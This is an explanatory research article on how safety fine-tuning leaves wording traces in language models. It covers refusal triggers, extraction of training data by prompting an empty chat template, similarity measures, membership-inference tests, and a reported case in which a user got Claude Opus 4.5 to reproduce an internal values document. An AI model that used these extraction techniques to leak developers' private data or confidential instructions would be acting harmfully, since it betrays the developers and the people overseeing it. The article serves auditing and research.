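# Lexical fingerprints of safety training data in language models

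## What a lexical fingerprint is and how safety training leaves one

A lexical fingerprint is a measurable pattern of wording, format or template in a language model's output that points to particular training data or a particular training signal. Safety fine-tuning, the later training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, is a good place to look for fingerprints because its examples closely resemble one another. Most developers keep those examples private, but outsiders might learn something about them from a fingerprint. A fingerprint might also help show whether a model refuses a request because it is dangerous or because it contains a familiar phrase.

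### One safety example

In an invented training example, a user writes, "Can you help me write a letter that gets my neighbor to reveal her bank PIN?" The developer supplies the answer, "I cannot help with that. Tricking someone into revealing a PIN is fraud, and your neighbor could lose her savings."

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) separates the harmful intent in the request (getting the PIN by deceit) from a harmless event (writing a letter) and generic help-seeking ("Can you help me"). Only the intent justifies a refusal, but the training example pairs the refusal with the whole sentence. Harmless wording that a model comes to associate with refusal in this way is a refusal trigger.

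The answer in a safety training example typically has two parts, a boilerplate refusal and a rationale that explains it. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that 1,922 of the 2,163 responses (about 89%) in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, a public safety dataset, open with a refusal and then explain it. They searched for stock refusal phrases, which could miss refusals worded differently, so the true share could be a little higher.

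The chat template is a fixed layout around both request and answer, with special markers that show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. Developers typically introduce it only after the model's initial training, as Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. The markers therefore appear almost exclusively in the later training data, which makes them useful for getting a model to regenerate that data.

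Safety datasets repeat themselves partly because some are built from templates, written by language models or drawn from older datasets. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviews 144 open datasets released between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-six of them expand a small set of human-written templates. Language models wrote all the prompts or questions in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023, and 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 take some or all of their entries from older ones. Only six of the 144 consist of examples made specifically for training, so the review is better evidence of how people write safety prompts than of what any commercial developer trains on. Because datasets borrow from one another, an auditor may trace a distinctive phrase to several of them.

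### What each stage of training raises

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. Each stage of training makes different tokens more probable.

Pretraining raises the likelihood of ordinary text across a very large corpus. The resulting base model can already continue a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave harmful instructions to the base version of Llama-2-7B and got harmful output 68.6% of the time. When they forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, so the model mostly lacked a tendency to start refusing.

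Supervised fine-tuning supplies that tendency. It applies the same next-token training to chosen pairs of requests and answers. For a request $x$ and a target answer $y$, training minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each token $y_t$ of the answer, given the request and the tokens before it. For the PIN letter, this pushes up "I", then "cannot" after "I", and so on to the end of the rationale. Thousands of answers with the same opening all push on the same few tokens. The request enters the formula only as a condition. So the answer's wording shapes what the model writes, while the request's wording shapes when the model writes it.

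Developers usually balance the harmful examples with harmless requests and helpful answers. Xue and colleagues give the harmful examples a weight of $\alpha$ and the harmless ones $1-\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1, nothing in this stage teaches the model that "Can you help me" is an innocent phrase.

Preference training works on pairs of answers and raises the likelihood of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. If two refusals of the PIN request differ only in style and raters slightly favor one, training can make its words more common without anyone having chosen them deliberately. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared how the base version of Llama 3.2-3B and its preference-trained Instruct version continued 9,853 medical abstracts. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times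 per million in the Instruct version's.

Juzek and Ward then asked people to choose between abstracts of similar content and length, and people chose the version with more such words 52.4% of the time. This preference is small but statistically significant, and Juzek and Ward suggest that training at scale entrenches it. The two models also differ in instruction tuning and safety training, so preference training is a plausible but unproven cause. An earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), lists the initial training data, the fine-tuning data, human feedback and sampling settings among the possible causes. If preference training is responsible, "nuanced" is a fingerprint of what raters liked rather than of any single document.

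In reinforcement learning there is no target answer at all. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training raises the likelihood of whatever earns reward. A common form of the objective, for a model $\pi$ and reward $r$, is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A grader that checks only for harmful content will give full marks to "I cannot help with that", whatever the rest of the answer is like. Barbero and colleagues found that many training questions became more likely after reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though nothing in the objective rewards reproducing them. Some rose from a probability of $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$, and the researchers do not know why.

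The stages also differ greatly in size. OLMo 2, a model with public training data, was trained on 939,000 supervised examples, 378,000 preference examples and 29,900 reinforcement-learning examples.

Safety training can have a very visible effect on a model's wording. Qi and colleagues gave two older models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. These openings are so consistent that a reader could tell the two models apart by their first three words.

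### What there is to recover, and what it would answer

An auditor might recover a string, which is an exact run of words such as "I cannot help with that", or a template, which is a fixed pattern with slots that answers can share even if they have no sentences in common. For example, answers that follow one template might all refuse, name the offense, and mention the victim.

The format of training documents leaves traces too. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared a fine-tuned model with its base model to find tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. The training documents contained false facts about cake baking and about Python code comments. The comparison found tokens about cakes and code, but also a cluster made almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, matching the all-caps headings in the training documents.

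What any of these finds is worth depends on the question. There are at least four, and they are easy to run together.

| Question | Applied to the PIN letter | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train on this example? | Is this request, with this refusal, in the training set? | Membership inference |
| What kind of data did the developer use? | Did people write the refusals, or did another model? | Classifying the source of the data |
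| Which examples caused this behavior? | Which training examples make the model refuse to help with a harmless letter? | Data attribution |
| Which cues does the model rely on now? | Does the refusal disappear without "Can you help me"? | Tests that change one cue at a time |

The answers can differ. A model may refuse the PIN request in the exact words of the training answer even though the developer never used that example, because the model learned the same opening from a thousand others. The example may also be in the training set but have made almost no difference. And a cue that the model relies on may come from pretraining, with safety training only strengthening it.

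### What an auditor can reach

An auditor with the least access sees only generated text. Some services also return token probabilities. Deeper access includes activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a text. Someone who has the weights can compute all of these and can also retrain the model, but may not have the training data, since a developer can release a model's weights and keep its data secret.

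The usual labels for these levels are black-box, grey-box and white-box, but papers define them differently, so it is safer to state exactly what the investigator has access to. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), grey-box access means that the service may return an output's probability as well as the output. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also counts limited access to activations as grey-box, and treats information about training data as a separate dimension. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has a system's logs and prompts but not its weights, and classes training data as white-box.

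"Behavior alone" covers generated text and token probabilities, but not activations, weights or training data. Token probabilities are included because they describe the output and can be estimated by sampling. For example, anyone who sends the PIN request a thousand times can estimate how often the reply starts with "I cannot". Sampling doesn't work for rare text, because a continuation with a probability of $10^{-11}$ will almost certainly never appear.

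Methods that use only a model's behavior can still have other requirements. Kocher and colleagues need only output scores, but they also need them from the base model. Barbero and colleagues work from generated text, but they must control the chat template, which closed services set themselves. They also need the real training set to check whether a generated example matches anything in it.

Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators often get only black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, defines four levels of assurance. Auditors would get access to subsets of the training data starting at the second level.

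### Scoring the evidence

Most tests of training data start from log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to each token of a text. Suppose that, after the PIN request, a fine-tuned model gives "I", "cannot" and "help" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of their product, 0.36, which is about −1.0. The base model gives the same tokens 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, for a product of 0.01 and a log-likelihood of about −4.6. The fine-tuned model's log-likelihood is higher by 3.6.

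Suppose an auditor computes this difference for eight examples and already knows which were in the training set. The four training examples score 3.6, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.4, and the other four score 1.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. If the auditor flags every score above 1.0, the test correctly flags three of the four training examples but also flags one of the other four, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 2.0 reduces that rate to zero, but the test then flags only two training examples.

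The AUC, or area under the curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen training example scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside the training data, with ties counting as half. Here the training example scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

An AUC of 0.81 would be a poor basis for accusing a developer of training on a particular sentence. At a false-positive rate of 25%, an auditor who tested 10,000 sentences that the developer had never used would flag about 2,500 of them. Safety data makes this problem worse. The score of 3.6 came from three words of boilerplate, and any refusal that began with those words after a similar request would score about as well, whether or not the developer had trained on it. The details that other examples don't share, such as the neighbor and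 her savings, give stronger evidence about a particular example.

### Memorizing a phrase and relying on it

Alignment is shallow when a model's safe behavior depends on surface features such as opening words, familiar cues or the chat template, though researchers use "shallow alignment" in more than one sense. In deep alignment, safe behavior depends on the meaning and likely consequences of a request, and it persists when the wording or format changes.

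Recovering a phrase from a model doesn't prove that its safety training is shallow, because a model can memorize a phrase without relying on it. A model might reproduce the PIN refusal word for word and still refuse the same scheme when the request is in another language and mentions no bank or letter. A model might also depend heavily on a cue that it never reproduces.

Kim and Kim tested for reliance directly by changing the training answers and measuring compliance with harmless requests that sound alarming. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety answers that contained only rationales, with no refusal statements, it complied with 71% of the harmless requests in one test set. Compliance fell to 44% when they put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, and to 39% when they put an explicit refusal statement there instead. A polite, meaningless opening therefore lowered compliance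 nearly as much as a real refusal, just by appearing regularly in answers to harmful requests.

In another experiment they added refusal statements only to answers whose requests contained a chosen word, about 51 of 256. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions about shooting dropped from 88% to 72%, while it stayed at 88% or above in the models that had learned to refuse on other words. This is good evidence of a learned cue, though the effect is small, at eight of the 50 questions for that word. The result for "money" is less clear. Compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when the chosen word was "drug", "kill", "steal" or "shoot", so most of that drop was not specific to training on "money".

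## Prompting a model to regenerate its training examples

The most direct way to look for training text is to get the model to write it, which researchers call extraction. Anyone running an open model can do this easily by giving it the first few tokens of its chat template with no request after them. The model will then write a request of its own, and some of these requests closely match ones the developer trained it on. It is harder to tell whether a close match means the model memorized a particular example.

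### Why an empty template produces a request

In a chat model's fine-tuning data, the marker that opens the user's turn comes right before a request. Normally a person supplies that request. If the prompt ends at the marker, the model writes a typical request itself. It might write "Can you help me write a letter to my landlord?" and then answer it.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this to make training data in *Magpie*. They gave two Llama 3 chat models only the text that marks the start of a user's turn and kept whatever request came out. They then sent each request back in the normal way to get an answer. Repeating this produced 4 million requests with answers, without any human-written examples to start from.

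The method worked even on models whose developers had masked the requests during fine-tuning. With masking, training scores only the answer's tokens, as in the previous section's formula for supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't directly make the requests more likely. Xu and colleagues guessed that the method still works because models keep an "implicit memorization of instruction distributions", but left the question for later work.

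Barbero and colleagues suggest how a masked request could become more likely anyway. One training step on a request $Q$ and its answer $A$ moves the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction that makes the answer more likely. If the step has size $\eta$, the log-probability of the request changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log P(A \mid Q)\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \log P(Q)$$

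This quantity is positive when the weight changes that make the answer more likely also make the request more likely. In the PIN example from the previous section, the request and the refusal both contain "neighbor" and "PIN", so some overlap between their weight changes seems plausible. Barbero and colleagues call the derivation speculation.

Experimental evidence suggests that masking the requests reduces the leak but does not eliminate it. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mainly study an attack that plants examples in the training data, but they also ran controls without the attack. In one, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,040 math examples and then asked it for questions on a long list of topics. Before fine-tuning, its output matched 0.36% of the training questions almost word for word. The figure rose to 2.31% after fine-tuning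 on requests and answers together, and to 0.93% when the requests were masked. The three results fell in the same order in all four combinations of model and dataset that they tested this way.

For safety data, this suggests that the wording of refusals should be easier to recover than that of the harmful requests that prompted them. Training directly teaches the model to produce the refusals, and the model may learn the requests only as a side effect.

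### Generating, embedding and matching

Barbero and colleagues tested whether the text a model generates from an empty template is training data. They used OLMo 2 because its fine-tuning data, a set of 939,000 supervised examples, is public.

They prompted the 13-billion-parameter version a million times with a start-of-text marker, the marker that opens the user's turn, and a line break, and let it continue from there.

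The researchers used an embedding model to compare the results with the training set. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The researchers removed the template markers, joined each training request to its answer, and embedded the pair as one text. All the vectors have length 1, so multiplying two of them together (the dot product) gives a similarity score, which is 1 when they point the same way.

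They then found the training example with the highest score for each generated text, and counted the text as memorized if that score passed 0.95.

The user marker makes the output more similar to the fine-tuning data. Across 1,000 generations per prompt, the average best score was 0.892 with the user marker and 0.857 with only the start-of-text marker.

Two texts can score as high as these averages without being near-copies. In one pair that scored 0.85, the generated text is a problem about the number of days between two dates, and the training example is about how long a professor will spend marking. Both mention a professor and student projects, and both have a step-by-step layout. A pair that scored 0.90 consists of two different problems about renting a car for $40 a day. The average generation is therefore about as similar to its nearest training example as these two car-rental problems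 are to each other. The claim of memorization is based on the texts that scored above 0.95, well above the average.

The researchers also ran the search in the other direction, finding the best match for each training example among the million generations. This measures coverage, or how much of the training set the model regenerates. The model was more likely to regenerate an example if similar text had appeared earlier in training, or if the fine-tuning data contained many versions of the same problem. Models may therefore regenerate the stock templates in safety data easily.

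### String similarity and embedding similarity

The older way to compare two texts is to count edits. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text and subtracting from 1 gives the normalized Levenshtein similarity:

$$1 - \frac{\text{Levenshtein}(A,B)}{\max(|A|,|B|)}$$

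The refusal "I cannot help with that" has 23 characters. Changing "cannot" to "can't" takes two edits, so the similarity is 1 − 2/23, or 0.91. Changing the whole sentence to "I am unable to assist with that", which has 31 characters and nearly the same meaning, takes 16 edits and lowers the similarity to 0.48.

Barbero and colleagues give an arithmetic example of the same problem. OLMo 2 generated a multiple-choice question asking for the value of $12^3 \times 6^4 \div 432$. The training set contains that question with the same correct answer, 5184, in the same position. The wrong options differ (for example, the generated text has 2456 where the training example has 2356), and so do some of the labels around the solution. The string similarity is 0.699 and the embedding similarity is 0.986. The pair therefore counts as memorized under the researchers' embedding threshold of 0.95, but not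 under the string threshold of 0.9 that they took from Google's Gemini 2.5 report.

It's hard to disagree with them about this pair, but the best evidence is a mistake that neither score isolates. Both texts give the working as "(12)3 x 64", with the exponents flattened into ordinary digits. Someone solving the problem from scratch would be very unlikely to write that.

String similarity fails in other ways too. In one case the model reproduced a question about a bank loan almost exactly and gave only the answer, while the training example also included five options and some reasoning. The extra text lowered the string similarity to 0.43, while the embedding similarity was 0.97. Long texts also tend to get lower string similarity scores.

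Barbero and colleagues conclude that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of the memorized data. In their summary for general readers, they restate this as models leaking at least ten times more training data than people had believed. The paper charts the two distributions of scores but doesn't state the two rates. The ratio also depends on the thresholds, which are 0.9 for string matching and 0.95 for embeddings. The researchers chose the embedding threshold by looking at examples.

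Furukawa and Oprea got a much smaller ratio. In their fine-tuned models without planted data, semantic matches covered about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many training questions as near-verbatim matches did. They used a different embedding model and looser thresholds for both measures, also chosen by inspection. The setups differ too much for this to refute the tenfold figure, but the size of the "undercount" clearly depends a lot on where researchers set the thresholds.

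Calling it an undercount also assumes that matches should be counted by meaning. That is probably right for someone who wants to copy a developer's training data, since a math problem with new numbers is just as useful. But an audit of wording can't rely on an embedding model that rates "I cannot" and "I am unable" as nearly identical, because that difference distinguishes Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals from Gemma's.

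The two measures can move in opposite directions. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports adjusting the activations of a small model, Pythia-2.8B, to suppress memorized text. At one setting, exact copying fell, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning but not exact copies rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. The paper warns that the similarity score can't separate leaked information from legitimate similarity. An auditor of wording should therefore report exact matches separately, along with the longest run of words that the two texts share. Measuring the longest shared run would have caught the loan question despite the extra text.

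### Same example or same kind of example

A generated question can resemble a training question because the model memorized the training question, or because it learned what such questions look like and wrote a new one. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that the generated texts should come from roughly the same distribution as the training data, but argue that they are far closer than one would expect. However, they don't measure how close one should expect them to be, since neither their main experiments nor their appendix includes a comparison with similar questions that OLMo 2 had not trained on.

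Some of the paper's examples show why this matters. In one, the model wrote about a girl named Emily who was 54 inches tall last year and grew 4 inches more than her brother. In the training example, she was 55 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her sister. This pair scored 0.95. Another pair with the same score consists of two lists of algebra exercises. The equations are all different, but both lists include "Solve this plz.", "Teacher asked me this", and a row of plus signs before the answer. The model recovered a template here but not that particular list, and the odd phrases and plus signs are better evidence of the template than the score is.

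Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* how large the error can be without a comparison. They gave the largest OLMo 2 model the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly. Half of the passages predated the model's training cutoff, so it had trained on them, and the other half came from entries dated after the cutoff.

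| Length of the continuation | Exact matches, trained passages | False-positive rate from unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, matches that the model would also produce on text it has never seen account for about 24% of the apparent extractions. At 50 tokens, the unseen passages almost never match (0.04%), and the single match was text that the model had probably seen after all.

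Stock refusals such as "I cannot help with that" are shorter still, so an exact match with one is very weak evidence. Furukawa and Oprea had a similar problem with a set of general and financial instructions that averaged only 12 tokens. Their models produced similar text before being fine-tuned on the set, so later matches were harder to attribute to training.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is another useful control. The match rate at least doubled after fine-tuning across all of Furukawa and Oprea's models and datasets, so chance resemblance can't explain most of the matches. But the rate before fine-tuning varied a lot. On one set of math questions, the semantic match rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1.28% to 2.73%, so nearly half of the final rate was present before fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.24% to 4.15%.

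This control is not enough to establish memorization, because fine-tuning on math questions also makes a model better at inventing similar ones. A stricter test would be to split a fine-tuning set at random, train on one half, and search both halves for the nearest match to each generated text. If the model had learned only the general style, about half of the matches would come from each half. Clearly more matches from the training half would be evidence of memorization. The halves need to be the same size because a search through 939,000 examples will usually find a closer match than a search through 1,000. Membership inference research uses related designs.

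### Questions from reinforcement learning

Barbero and colleagues repeated the experiment on Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers made by training the base model Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on public math problems. This time the opening was mostly ordinary English, a paragraph of instructions that the developers had placed before every problem. The researchers recovered several training questions word for word from 100,000 samples. One of them, which is too specific to have appeared by chance, asks for the quotient of $3z^4 - 4z^3 + 5z^2 - 11z + 2$ divided by $2 + 3z$.

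The model may have first learned these questions during pretraining, though, before reinforcement learning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public test set. It reproduced the remaining text exactly for 21.2% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, but did so for none of a set of newer problems. Qwen2.5-7B had evidently seen many public math problems during pretraining. Neither paper checks how far those problems overlap with Open-Reasoner-Zero's training set.

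Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the question's probability rose from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$ during reinforcement learning, as the previous section mentioned. For a text with probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. If these figures apply to the opening that the researchers used, 100,000 samples would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of containing the question before reinforcement learning and a 63% chance afterwards. So reinforcement learning may have made questions from pretraining much easier to recover. It may also have made all math questions more likely after that opening, including ones outside the training set, but the paper doesn't test this.

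### Training a new model on the output

If the generated data resembles the original closely enough, it should work as a replacement. Barbero and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 generated examples that they had filtered with Google's Gemini 2.5. They compared the resulting model with one they had fine-tuned on the original data.

The two models scored within five percentage points of each other on seven of eight benchmarks. The model trained on generated data did better on school-level math problems (78.5% against 73.8%) and worse on competition math (17.1% against 20.8%). On the eighth benchmark, a test of following precise instructions, that model scored 50.3% against 66.2%. The researchers suspect their method generated too few examples of that kind.

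They did something similar with reinforcement learning. They trained a model on 57,000 math problems, sampled new problems from it, and used 57,000 of those to train a fresh copy of the base model. The copy's scores on four math benchmarks were comparable to the first model's.

This is good evidence that a model's output can substitute for its training data, which should worry developers who want to keep that data secret. It is much weaker evidence that the output copies the training data, because new problems in the same style could teach a model just as well. Xu and colleagues had already trained a competitive chat model on Magpie data without establishing where the requests came from. Training on another model's output also passes on that model's style, which makes it harder to infer where a model's data came from.

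The drop in instruction-following may matter more for safety. It suggests that sampling from an empty template can miss a specialized part of the training set with little effect on the other benchmarks. None of the eight benchmarks tests refusals, so a similar gap in the safety data would not have shown up.

### The missing safety data

Barbero and colleagues use "alignment data" to mean any data that developers select to steer a model, including data for mathematics, reasoning and long documents. All the examples they print above the 0.95 threshold are math problems or common-sense puzzles. They report no separate result for safety examples.

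One training example in the paper's appendix looks like safety data. It asks for a story about a character's journey of self-discovery and says to leave out any "refusal language". The generated text that matched it is a harmless question about a film that also involves a journey of self-discovery, but the two texts have little else in common. The match scored 0.80, well below the threshold.

Harmful requests may be rare in the text a model generates from an empty template. When Xu and colleagues ran a safety classifier over their Magpie data, it flagged less than 1% as potentially harmful. At that rate, a million samples would contain fewer than 10,000 such examples, and only some would be close to anything in the training set. The figure comes from Llama 3, so it is only a rough guide to other models.

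An auditor could try to steer the output by putting a short description of the assistant before the user's turn, as Xu and colleagues did to get requests in Chinese or about math. Describing a safety hotline or a content moderator might bring out more of the safety data. But the prompt may then supply some of the words that the auditor hopes to find. When Cooper and colleagues used a search procedure to optimize prompts to produce a famous quotation, the prompts often contained words from the quotation. They suggest running the same procedure on comparable text that the model wasn't trained on. If the model produces that text just as often, the procedure's success is not evidence that a text was in the training data.

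Studying the refusal is easier than trying to regenerate the original request. The auditor writes a harmful request, samples many answers from the model, and looks for long passages that recur. This targets the part of the example that the model was directly trained to produce. Without the training set, though, the auditor can show only that a passage is stable, not that someone wrote it into the data. Finding nothing distinctive also proves little because, as Cooper and colleagues stress, a model can memorize text that a particular prompt fails to bring out.

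### Closed models and Claude's values document

On a closed service, a user normally can't end the prompt right after the marker that opens the user's turn. Barbero and colleagues say an attacker would have to imitate the markers, which they consider difficult but perhaps not impossible. Another option is to send a blank message. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) describes an audit that begins with blank queries and then alters the replies to make new, more varied prompts. The audit is meant to map the overall distribution of the fine-tuning data, so it is better suited to finding a style than a particular sentence.

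The best-known recovery from a closed model used neither trick. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for its system message, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’*, the reply mentioned a document called "soul_overview". When Weiss asked for that document, the model produced an 11,000-word guide to its own values and conduct. He said he asked ten times and got the same text each time.

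Such consistency suggests that the document is real, since an invented one would probably vary from one attempt to the next. Futurism's *Funk Soul AI Models* reports that Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that "we did train Claude on it". She added that such recoveries are not always completely accurate, though most are "pretty faithful".

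In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values it wants its general-access models to have. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, treats this as the official release of the document Weiss had found and gives its length as more than 35,000 tokens. The text Weiss recovered has 11,000 words, which in English is usually about 15,000 tokens, so the published version is more than twice as long. It confirms what kind of document Weiss had found, but researchers can't use it to check his text word by word.

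The case shows that a closed model can reproduce a long training document in an ordinary conversation. It is weaker evidence that a model can reproduce safety examples like the PIN refusal, because a guide to values explains how the model should behave and may contain none of the refusals that the developer trained it on. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic also uses the constitution to create synthetic training data and to rank responses. A phrase from the constitution that appears in one of Claude's refusals could therefore have come from the document itself, from an example that another model wrote using the document, or from a ranking that favored answers in its style.

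## Testing whether a given example or dataset was used

Membership inference tests whether a developer trained on a text the auditor already has, such as the PIN request with its refusal. Extraction needs no such text, because the auditor collects whatever the model writes. Membership inference suits someone with a safety dataset, whether their own or a public one, who suspects that a developer used it. A test on one example is rarely strong enough to support an accusation. Hundreds of weak results can be strong enough together, but only if the auditor has a fair set of unused examples to compare them with.

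### Scores for a single text

The simplest score is the model's loss on the text, which is the average negative log-probability of its $n$ tokens:

$$L_\theta(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Training lowers the loss on training examples, so a low loss is some evidence that an example was in the training data. But predictable text has a low loss even if the model never trained on it. For example, "I cannot help with that" will have a low loss on almost any chat model.

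The usual correction uses a reference model, a comparable model that was not trained on the data. The score becomes $L_{\text{ref}}(x) - L_\theta(x)$, which is high when the text is much easier for the audited model to predict than for the reference model. The same comparison gave three words of the PIN refusal a score of 3.6 earlier, but here it is averaged over tokens. According to Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, the best reference is the base model the developer started from, because the difference then isolates what fine-tuning changed. An auditor without a reference model can divide the loss by the text's compressed size under zlib, a standard compression program, which partly corrects for repetitive text.

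Min-K% drops the easy tokens instead. If $S$ is the $k$% of tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The assumption is that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few very improbable words (Wu and Cao, 2025, *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*). In the PIN refusal, "savings" would probably be one of these words, but "I cannot" would not.

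Chen and colleagues studied which tokens in a text help show whether a model was trained on it. They fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-2.8B, on 10,000 synthetic educational texts and measured how much the loss on each token fell. The average drop was 0.393 on the training texts and 0.331 on 10,000 unused texts of the same kind. The largest drops did not help tell the two sets apart, because they were on words common throughout the dataset, which the model had learned to expect in any similar text. The clearest difference was among tokens that fine-tuning had made harder to predict, whose loss rose slightly less in the training texts.

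Because a few huge drops can swamp an average, Chen and colleagues replaced the average with a vote. They slide a window of $w$ tokens along the text and count how often the audited model beats the reference inside it:

$$T_w(x) = \frac{1}{n-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-w+1}\mathbb{1}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\left(\ell_j^{\text{ref}}-\ell_j^{\theta}\right) > 0\right]$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss on token $j$, and the bracket equals 1 when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The final score averages $T_w$ over several window sizes.

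In an invented example, the loss on eight tokens of an unused refusal falls by 1.5, 2.1, 0, −0.2, −0.3, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.4, where the first three tokens are "I cannot help". On eight tokens of a real training example, it falls by 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The averages are 0.30 and 0.20, so the reference-model score wrongly ranks the unused refusal above the training example. With three-token windows, the unused refusal gets two votes out of six and the training example gets all six.

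Across eleven datasets, the window score had an average AUC of 0.839, against 0.754 for the best of the thirteen older methods that Chen and colleagues tried. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 14.6% of the training texts, while the older method detected 5.2%. That is a big improvement, but an auditor would still miss about six in seven training texts.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) also discards the easy tokens, keeping only the positions where the model's top guess is wrong. Its score is the total rise in log-probability at those positions divided by the total fall. With GPT-2 fine-tuned on encyclopedia text, this method identified 66.3% of training texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. The score would mostly exclude a stock refusal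 opening, since a safety-trained model guesses those words correctly.

### Why fine-tuning data is easier to detect

A model trains on most of its pretraining text about once. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that Duan and colleagues tried to detect which text had been used to pretrain Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, and did barely better than chance. They attributed this to the enormous size of the corpus, the single pass over it, and near-duplicates that make used and unused text harder to tell apart.

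Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than pretraining sets, developers often train on them several times, and little training follows to overwrite the traces they leave. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, measured how fast these traces build up in Qwen2-7B. For math problems with worked solutions, a test based on plain loss had an AUC of 0.491 before fine-tuning, 0.661 after one pass and 0.908 after two.

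The fine-tuning method matters as much as the number of passes. LoRA takes less compute than updating every weight because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on news articles by updating every weight, their test caught 82.6% of the training texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 1.5% when they used LoRA. For Llama-2-7B, the test caught 99.0% with full fine-tuning and 17.6% with LoRA. A negative result therefore means very little unless the auditor knows how the developer fine-tuned the model.

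An auditor who has token probabilities but no base model can instead use the method from *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025). It puts examples similar to the candidate text in the prompt and measures how much they raise the text's likelihood. The increase is smaller if the model has already learned the text. On a set of medical conversations, the method reached an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.837 for Min-K%.

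Most of these experiments made detection easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers fine-tuned a model on one dataset and tested it straight away, while real post-training uses many datasets and several stages. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on the public training data of OLMo 2, the model family from the extraction experiments. Averaged over four model sizes, plain loss had an AUC of 0.56 for pretraining data and 0.66 for post-training data. The best methods, including the zlib score, one of the oldest and simplest, averaged 0.68 over all stages.

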